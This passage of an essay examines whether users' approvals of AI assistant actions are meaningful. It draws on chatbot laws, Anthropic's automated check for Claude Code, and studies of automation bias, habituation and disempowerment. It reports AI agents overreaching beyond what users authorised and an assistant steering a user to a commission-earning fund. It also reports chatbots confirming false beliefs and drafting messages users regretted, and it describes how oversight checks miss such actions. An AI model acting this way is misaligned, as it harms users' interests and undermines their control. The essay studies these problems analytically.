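State chatbot laws give adults few protections beyond a short set of rules that cover all users. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the laws share these rules and add further protections for minors. Washington's law, for example, restricts chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or soliciting gifts and in-app purchases from them (IAPP, *A view from DC*), but a lonely adult could be just as easy to sell to. Most of the twelve laws also cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time, and nearly all exempt chatbots for business purposes. Lawyers could argue about whether the laws cover an assistant that pays a user's bills and also chats with them in the evenings.

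Later laws have also concentrated on children. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a ban on 12 categories of chatbot feature for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A California law of September 2026 requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). This law could unintentionally protect adults too, if operators find age checks too troublesome.

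The clearest protections that don't depend on user approval are provisions that make companies liable for specific harms to minors and prohibit disclaimers of that liability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists such provisions from New York, Virginia and Washington. A model bill promoted by EPIC, a privacy group, comes closer to Ruth's problem because it would stop chatbots from falsely presenting themselves as able to give qualified financial advice. But it would still let companies train on adults' data if the adults consented.

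JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, but little evidence yet that particular design features cause it. It recommends that every user start with a version that flatters less and does not imitate empathy, and that leaving never be harder than staying. Users could opt in to a warmer version, which respects their wishes. But someone already attached to the warmer version would probably opt back in, which would again raise the question of whether her reliance makes her approval invalid. JCOTS also warns that state attorneys general, who enforce most chatbot laws, often lack the staff to do so.

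### Lessons from family law

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington argues that lawmakers should learn from how family law treats attachment. Attachment makes people easier to harm, and if the state stays out of the relationship, the stronger party keeps its power. Leaving companies free to design AI companions as they like is therefore a choice that favours the companies.

Family law also helps decide which advice to regulate. The state does not regulate a friend who listens to someone's troubles, but it licenses people who sell therapy. Before companies market a therapy chatbot, Huntington would make them meet standards such as having evidence that it works and preventing romantic or sexual exchanges. By the same reasoning, a neighbour may recommend a fund to Ruth, but a company that sells her an assistant to manage her money should have to show that the assistant gives sound advice.

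Huntington suggests that lighter measures, such as warning labels, may be appropriate for adults who use AI companions too much, out of respect for their autonomy. Stricter rules would protect minors. But a warning only helps people who read and heed it, and asking for approval has the same weakness.

Divorce law suggests a stronger protection. Courts can award support to a spouse who lost earning power by caring for the family, even if she took on that role willingly. The same idea could extend to a user who has lost the ability to run her own affairs. If Ruth wanted to leave, the provider might have to give her a list of her bills, due dates and accounts, and keep paying the bills for a few months while she learned to manage them herself. Her next refusal would then do her less harm, though this would not show that any earlier approval was valid.

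### An automated check in place of prompts

Providers can also limit an assistant directly, by having software review its actions and asking the user only occasionally. Anthropic has done this with Claude Code, an assistant that writes and runs programs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans would use an automated check by default. The check lets safe actions proceed without a prompt and blocks risky ones. On 22 October Anthropic said it would make this the default in most Claude apps from the following week, extending it well beyond programming.

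Anthropic compared the two methods using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Under the automated check, 2.4% did. The check also did better than people in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

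These results are encouraging, but Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and did not assign users to a method at random. People who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions under the automated check about 2.6 times as often as sessions with manual approval, serious harm would have been equally common under both methods. Still, the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

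The check should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party, which is Anthropic's example. Users who want to do this can switch the check off or run the command themselves. A similar rule might stop Ruth's assistant from ever moving more than £1,000 out of her savings, while leaving her free to ring the bank and move the money herself. Because such a rule limits the assistant and not Ruth's legal powers, it avoids much of the objection that protecting dependent people treats them as incompetent.

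### Who decides what the user would have authorized?

When the check lets an action through, however, the judgment that the user would have authorized it is not her own, and it can be wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that, in tests on 52 real actions in which the assistant had overreached while working for employees, the check missed nine (17%).

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, one user asked the assistant to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the record of earlier changes, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, the check treated a user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. Parents at Alder Hey similarly complained that their consent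 to the keeping of tissue had not covered organs.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, although Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In every case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and nobody knows how the check performs on overreach that people fail to notice.

Even an imperfect check could make approval more meaningful. Suppose Ruth's assistant takes 1,000 actions a year and overreaches in five of them. A check that misses 17% of overreach would stop about four of the five. In Anthropic's tests the check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would add about four of Ruth's. If the assistant asked her about every blocked action, she would face eight questions a year instead of 1,000. That is few enough that she might read them all, and half would concern real overreach.

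But correctly predicting that Ruth would say yes is not the same as having her consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would surely want it, but must ask a patient who is awake. If anything permits the assistant to act without asking, it is the standing permission the user gave by choosing to work this way. Making the check the default weakens that argument, because many users will never have chosen it. Anthropic shows users a notice and doesn't change the settings of those who have fixed their own default, but treating everyone else as having agreed looks a lot like the inference from silence that Solove calls a fiction. This matters a great deal when the assistant is handling Ruth's savings, but hardly at all when it is paying a gas bill that she would pay anyway and can query later.

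Programming is also an unusually favourable case, because nearly everyone agrees that deleting a live database is harmful, and neither Anthropic nor its customers gain from it. Whether moving £30,000 into a fund is harmful depends on what Ruth wants the money for, and a provider that earns a commission profits from the transfer its own check should flag. Solove is sceptical of automating consent to data use for a related reason, because each decision requires weighing a particular risk against a particular benefit. For financial decisions, someone independent of the provider should therefore at least test the check, and the assistant should keep asking about large transfers. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes carefully, and says its own check is no substitute for doing so.

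### What Ruth would be owed

On this approach, the provider's conduct before it asked Ruth to approve the transfer matters more than whether her approval was valid. If it steered her to an expensive fund to earn a commission, it was disloyal and should compensate her, even if she read every word before approving. She would then have a claim against the provider even when the fund company is entitled to keep her money. But she could recover only what the disloyalty cost her. If the fund lost a third of its value and a cheaper fund holding the same shares would have fallen as far, she would get back a few hundred pounds in charges, not the £10,000 she lost. She could claim the larger sum only if a loyal and competent adviser would have told her to leave her savings where they were.

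If the provider met its duties and Ruth knew she was putting her savings at risk, the transfer should stand. No duty or automated check can determine whether she would rather have safe savings or a chance of more. The provider has to ask her, and she must answer with the understanding that the other views require. The provider's duties leave her less to check, because she no longer needs to look for hidden commissions.

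They help her more with the data request. Under Solove's proposal, her click would permit only uses she could reasonably expect and that put her interests first. If the provider had already used her health questions to steer her towards more expensive insurance, it would have broken its duties to her, whether or not she had understood the request or felt able to refuse it.

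## Whether users examine what they approve, and which designs help

An assistant that asks Ruth before making a large transfer protects her only if she reads the request. If she decides not to read it, one can argue that her approval is still valid, because adults are entitled to make that choice and checking every gas bill would waste her time. But if people mostly click out of habit, many approvals involve no such decision. Researchers can test whether people examine requests and answers by planting one that a careful person would refuse and counting how many people refuse it.

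### From cockpits to clinics

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result from it. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as Ruth would if she approved the fund despite having read elsewhere that it was expensive. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them, as Ruth would if she never asked about an exit charge because the assistant had not raised it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias in terms of attention, which suggests that sensible and conscientious people can make these errors too.

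Expertise only partly protects users from an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ruth had seen a much longer run of correct work, about 520 bill payments, before the assistant suggested a fund.

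### Physicians who use language models

A language model gives its reasons in fluent prose, which might make its mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

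Neither training nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected the participants. But the comparison group received correct advice from ChatGPT rather than no advice, so the gap between the groups may reflect the help from good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone before seeing any advice. They then saw an assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

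In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the assistant, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These physicians examined what they were accepting, and sometimes examining it misled them. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its sources look better than they were. Still, the result complicates the advice to Ruth to open the fund's documents. If the assistant chooses which page she sees, a genuine page about past returns could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

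Two trials are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot with real patients and checked whether physicians had copied its assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who worked without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with a model that reads tissue images, not a chatbot. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting its error did harm in 12 of those.

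Harm was rare in the pathology trial partly because the model was wrong only about 2% of the time, whereas Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made 30% of the later suggestions in their study wrong. When a system is as accurate as the pathology model, harm will be rare even if people seldom check its output.

### What people do with permission prompts

Unlike the physicians, who were solving a problem with advice, Ruth was answering a request for permission to act. The closest evidence on such requests comes from Claude Code, a programming assistant whose permission prompts Anthropic has largely replaced with an automated check. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts, and suggested that many were clicking reflexively. The figure alone doesn't show this, because users who examined every request closely would also approve 97% if that many were fine.

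Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for whole tasks. This suggests that users are willing to say no when a request makes them think. But programmers may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which would rarely be a reason to refuse a single routine command.

A better test is to plant a request that users should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

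This decline is consistent with habituation but does not prove it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The study may also exaggerate how careless people are. The testers worked in a test environment, so they would have lost nothing of their own if a file had been deleted. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed, correctly, that the command could do no damage. Anthropic ran the study itself and published it to support its decision to make the automated check the default. Independent researchers might well find more caution among people with their own files at risk. But even if those people refused three times as often as the testers, they would still approve 59% of clearly dangerous commands.

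### Habituation or earned trust

Approving more over time can also be a sensible response to good work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who regularly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22%.

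In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents were not proposing smaller changes that needed less review, either.

But the agents may also have improved, since their makers updated them during those months. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they didn't measure the code's quality. They still favour habituation, because they think reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. This argument is weak, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and rarer errors make each check less worthwhile. Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half the changes they looked at, far below the 97% for permission prompts.

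Experienced users of Claude Code give it more control. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the assistant run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less favorable conclusion from the same figures, that these users give the assistant more freedom without intervening much more often.

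The figures are compatible with either reading. Users who approve each step can object by clicking "no", but users who have turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions need not mean closer attention. Anthropic counted interruptions but did not plant mistakes for users to find, so we do not know how many serious errors these users would catch.

Watching and stepping in also suits some tasks better than others. It works for a half-hour programming job that leaves a record the user can restore. Ruth's transfer happens in a moment and she may not be able to undo it cheaply, so she needs to notice any problem with the fund before she clicks.

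### Showing people what an action will do

A better approval screen might help users notice problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. In one example, a user tells an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. The assistant copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file's name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

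The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. A second design added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of the assistant's actions. The last design, a consequence display, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the instruction and showed that the assistant had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, with links to the records that proved it. The user had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

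Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the short description, 43.3% with the exact details, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the consequence display. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. The consequence display's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The display seemed to save some effort, since the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 39 for the log. Both took about twice as long as the short description.

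For Ruth, a consequence display might begin with her original request for help with her bills. It could then show that the transfer would move all her savings from an account where they cannot fall in value to a fund where they can, and that the provider earns £300 if she agrees. Her four-line summary described the fund, but she needed to know more than the fund's merits.

The display's accuracy still depends on whoever writes it. The researchers' software for detecting consequences failed to flag 13 of 120 planted violations, either because it missed them or because it could not reach a verdict. A confident summary that leaves something out could cause the automation bias that the display is meant to prevent. The display also did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those whether they saw the log or the display.

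### What a yes is worth as evidence

A yes is weak evidence when people approve bad requests almost as readily as good ones. Experiments let us put a number on this by dividing the approval rate for safe actions by the approval rate for unsafe ones, which gives what statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

odds that the action is safe after a yes = odds before × (approval rate for safe actions ÷ approval rate for unsafe actions)

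A ratio of 1 means that the click is worthless as evidence. We can do the same for refusals by dividing the refusal rate for unsafe actions by the refusal rate for safe ones. The counts in the 80-person study give these results:

| Screen | Safe requests approved (of 120) | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Value of a yes | Value of a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 110 | 66 | 1.67 | 5.40 |
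| Exact details | 108 | 52 | 2.08 | 5.67 |
| Full log | 105 | 39 | 2.69 | 5.40 |
| Consequence display | 103 | 29 | 3.55 | 5.35 |

When half of all requests are safe, 62.5% of the actions users approve after seeing the short description are safe. With the consequence display, this rises to 78%, which still leaves more than one in five approved actions unsafe.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that a refusal was about equally informative about whether a request was safe on every screen, and always more informative than an approval. On the better screens, people refused more unsafe requests but also slightly more safe ones, in nearly the same proportion. Even people who saw very little information usually had a reason for refusing, which further supports treating a refusal as final and an approval as provisional.

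Anthropic's figures suggest that a user's approval is much weaker evidence that a command is safe. If users approve 97% of ordinary prompts and 86.4% of dangerous ones, they are only 1.1 times as likely to approve an ordinary prompt as a dangerous one. After 50 prompts, when about 95% approve the dangerous command, the ratio falls to 1.02. These ratios are rough because the 97% rate comes from real users and the other two rates come from paid testers. They suggest that an approval late in a long session is hardly evidence that the command is safe.

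Better screens also lead people to refuse more safe requests, a problem that is easy to miss in the study because half its requests were unsafe. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and that people behaved as they did in the study. They would approve 55 of the unsafe requests with the short description and only 24 with the consequence display, but with the consequence display they would also refuse almost 600 more of the safe ones. That is worthwhile for a £30,000 transfer, because Ruth can always change a no to a yes the next day, but for gas bills it would soon make the assistant useless. People would probably also become less careful if nearly every request were safe, so the 24 is likely to be too low.

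The ratio measures how well approvals track safety, not whether a particular person authorized a request. Someone who understands a risky request and wants it anyway has authorized it, although her approval lowers the ratio. The figures are also averages, so a group with a ratio of 1.67 may include some people who read everything and others who read nothing. Someone who thinks that competent adults' approvals are valid can therefore accept all these numbers and say that everyone had a fair chance to look. But given these numbers, a provider can't cite a log of approvals as proof that its users examined what they approved.

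### Rules written in advance

If people stop reading prompts, it might help to have them set rules once, while they are paying attention, for the assistant to follow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven were overreach, such as reading their private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

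One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided case by case and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-writing and case-by-case groups was statistically reliable.

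Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which deferred the decision, so the rules themselves were not too permissive. When the assistant did ask, people in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133 on the spot.

It is unclear why writing rules was associated with more approvals. Participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, or they may have seen the requests as more legitimate because they had asked to see them. The comparison is also imperfect because this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment. The overall result was similar among participants recruited earlier.

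Private information is the clearest case. Neither of the two actions that involved reading it was necessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked both with no loss to the user. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since people could not know in advance that they would lose nothing by refusing, but it made their protection depend on how carefully they would read a prompt later.

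Some of these approvals may have been valid authorizations. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not require it, but a person can welcome help she did not ask for. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, some participants said the assistant should never take certain actions, but they later approved 24 of 56 such actions when it asked. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have just gone along with the request. The difference matters for Ruth, who might have said two years ago that nobody else should ever move her savings.

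Experienced programmers, by contrast, tend to write rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Nearly every such rule let the assistant do practically anything, for instance by allowing any Python program. A standing permission with a specific limit, such as a maximum of £200 to companies Ruth has paid before, would avoid both this problem and that of people without technical training, who mostly wrote rules that decided nothing. The provider would probably have to suggest such limits, since few people seem to write them unprompted.

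Yan's participants felt in control whichever design they used, and those who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the others. A provider therefore can't use users' reports of feeling in control to judge whether its permission screens work.

### Reassurance without accuracy

Some designs make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking answers that an AI agent had found on the web. They designed a display that marked each task requirement with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the evidence. The ticks followed the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick.

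Twelve employees of a large technology firm used both this display and the ordinary one. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in such a small study. The detailed results imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the ordinary one.

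The assistant could easily do something similar for Ruth by ticking off "matches your goals", "low charges" and "suitable for your age" beside the fund. She might find this helpful and approve with more confidence. But if the ticks came from the same reasoning that chose the fund, they would add nothing to the assistant's recommendation.

A warning from a separate source did better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. The suggestions for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each suggestion. The scores averaged the judgments of three different language models. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points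 higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

A red light might make Ruth stop and think, but, like an automated check, it should not be controlled by a provider that earns a commission on the fund. Users may also come to rely on the light as they once relied on the assistant, and stop reading when it is green.

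Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before or while they receive the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did something similar when they wrote down their own answers first, but because all of them did so, the study can't show whether this helped. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing as a remedy in future work on agents.

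The "allow" button on Ruth's screen might stay inactive until she typed the largest loss she would accept. Her answer would show the provider whether she knew she could lose money, which a click does not. If she had to do this for every gas bill, she would soon do it without thinking, so the step would probably work best if it appeared only for large or unusual requests and looked different from her everyday prompts. It still couldn't reveal an exit charge that the assistant had overlooked.

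### Habituated users and dependent users

Most of these experiments measure habituation or reliance, and very few provide any evidence about dependence. Yan's participants were new to the assistant and finished in about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers could stop using the coding assistant as soon as the session ended. None of these people had lost a skill to the assistant, needed it to run a household or felt attached to it. Many of them still approved things they should have refused, so an approval can mean very little even when the user isn't dependent on the assistant.

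*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing dependence. The researchers asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an assistant that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, which the researchers had warned covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

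Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How much people already used AI agents made no detectable difference to this rate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated study of breast imaging with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias.

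Both studies are small, and people who use AI agents often are not necessarily dependent on them, so the results do not establish that heavy use is harmless as long as the user keeps her skills. A beginner never had the skill, whereas the worry about Ruth is partly that she has lost one. If losing a skill is much the same as never having had it, these results support the view that dependence can undermine an approval by taking away the ability to judge, though they do not show that using an assistant causes the loss.

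Dissanayake and colleagues also found that an obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it holds up, a long run of correct payments would be very poor preparation for judging a fund, and one visible mistake over a gas bill that week might have protected Ruth better than any wording on the screen.

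A study of both dependence and screen design would recruit people who had used an assistant for years. It would measure their dependence with questionnaires like those that separate practical from emotional reliance, and test how well they could manage without the assistant. It would then plant harmful requests on several kinds of approval screen and compare how often more and less dependent users approved them. If a clearer screen helped both groups equally, the problem would be mostly habit, and providers could greatly reduce it through design. If it helped only the less dependent users, the more dependent ones would need help beyond a better screen.

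Ruth may have approved the fund because the request looked like the hundreds before it. In that case, a screen that set out what would happen to her savings might have made her stop. But she may have read all four lines closely and still had no way to tell whether they were true. A clearer display would then explain the transfer better, but she would still be relying on the assistant for the information.

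## Whether attachment and deference change what users agree to

Ruth may have clicked "allow" because she enjoys the assistant's company, or because she has come to trust its judgment more than her own. A clearer screen would do little to change either motive. Records of real conversations indicate roughly how often people defer to an assistant in this way, and experiments help explain why. Very few of these studies involve approvals, so applying them to Ruth's two clicks is mostly inference.

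### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. After talking to an assistant, this person might wrongly believe the forest is scrubland, feel pressured to put economic needs above wildlife, or submit a comment drafted by the assistant that misstates their position.

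Transcripts seldom reveal what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether this harms the patient depends on what the doctor does. The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment. After filtering out irrelevant conversations, they had a language model rate the rest on a scale from none to severe.

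| What the researchers looked for | Severe in about | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up facts |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | The user leaves moral questions to the assistant |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |
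| Amplifying factor: vulnerability | 1 in 300 | The user is in an acute crisis |
| Amplifying factor: attachment | 1 in 1,200 | The user's sense of identity depends on the assistant |
| Amplifying factor: dependence | 1 in 2,500 | The user cannot get through the day without the assistant |
| Amplifying factor: treating the assistant as an authority | 1 in 3,900 | The user submits to the assistant's wisdom |

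Severe potential was rare, occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations even for distorted beliefs. Mild potential occurred in between one in 70 and one in 50. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. The figure for business and finance was about 1%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

Conversations with more severe amplifying factors generally had more potential for disempowerment, partly because the definitions overlap. A user who brings nearly every decision to the assistant may be rated as dependent and, for the same behavior, as having severe potential for distorted actions.

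The study would probably miss someone like Ruth because it examined one conversation at a time, and none of hers would look unusual. She asks about a bill, chats about her day and never says that she couldn't manage alone. The figure of one in 2,500 therefore measures how often people reveal severe dependence in a conversation, not how many users are dependent. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

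The researchers do not think deference is disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Losing a skill need not be disempowering either, since someone with GPS does not need to navigate by the stars. By this standard, Ruth could leave her bills to the assistant for the rest of her life without being disempowered. But she would be disempowered if she most wanted her savings to be safe and approved a risky fund because the assistant favoured it.

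### From potential to actual harm

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, because a user who sends a message and regrets it may never tell the assistant.

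In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods, and most went on believing them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result.

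Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push these users. The users asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Many accounts of consent define a lack of freedom as control by someone else, and if Anthropic's description is right, it is hard to say that anyone else controlled these users' choices. But a company decides whether its assistant writes the message straight away or first asks what the user wants to say. The users' willingness doesn't settle whether the company should have designed the assistant differently.

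In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings, whether the potential effect was on beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, but still above average when users had taken on false beliefs.

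People who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell whether these users would have preferred an answer that left more of the decision to them. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a real wish to defer. Even so, a provider that trained its assistant to earn high ratings might teach it to encourage deference. The researchers used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies to test one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often such replies appeared.

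### Does using an assistant make people dependent?

Conversation records can't show whether assistants make people dependent or dependent people use assistants more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that investigated this question. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

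By the end of the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to spend, so people who were already becoming attached may have chatted more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

The features that the researchers assigned at random had small effects, some of them unexpected. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, those who typed ended up about 0.1 points more dependent on a five-point scale than those who spoke to it. People given personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than people who chose their own. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with greater dependence. Perhaps users can become attached to an assistant without confiding in it, in which case two years of gas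 bills could have mattered as much as Ruth's evening chats.

Even these comparisons are not fully reliable. People who spoke to ChatGPT used it for longer than people who typed, so comparing only those who spent equal time may mean comparing different sorts of people. An exploratory analysis also found that older participants tended to end up more dependent, though "older" is relative to an average age of 40. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more also tended to end up more dependent, but trust could be either a cause or a result of dependence.

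### What the scales miss

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), identifies the trial's measure of emotional dependence as the ADS-9, a questionnaire about how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they think they need it. After one week, the average score was only 1.45 out of 5. The trial therefore provides evidence mostly about people who were hardly dependent, and little about someone whose household would stop running without an assistant.

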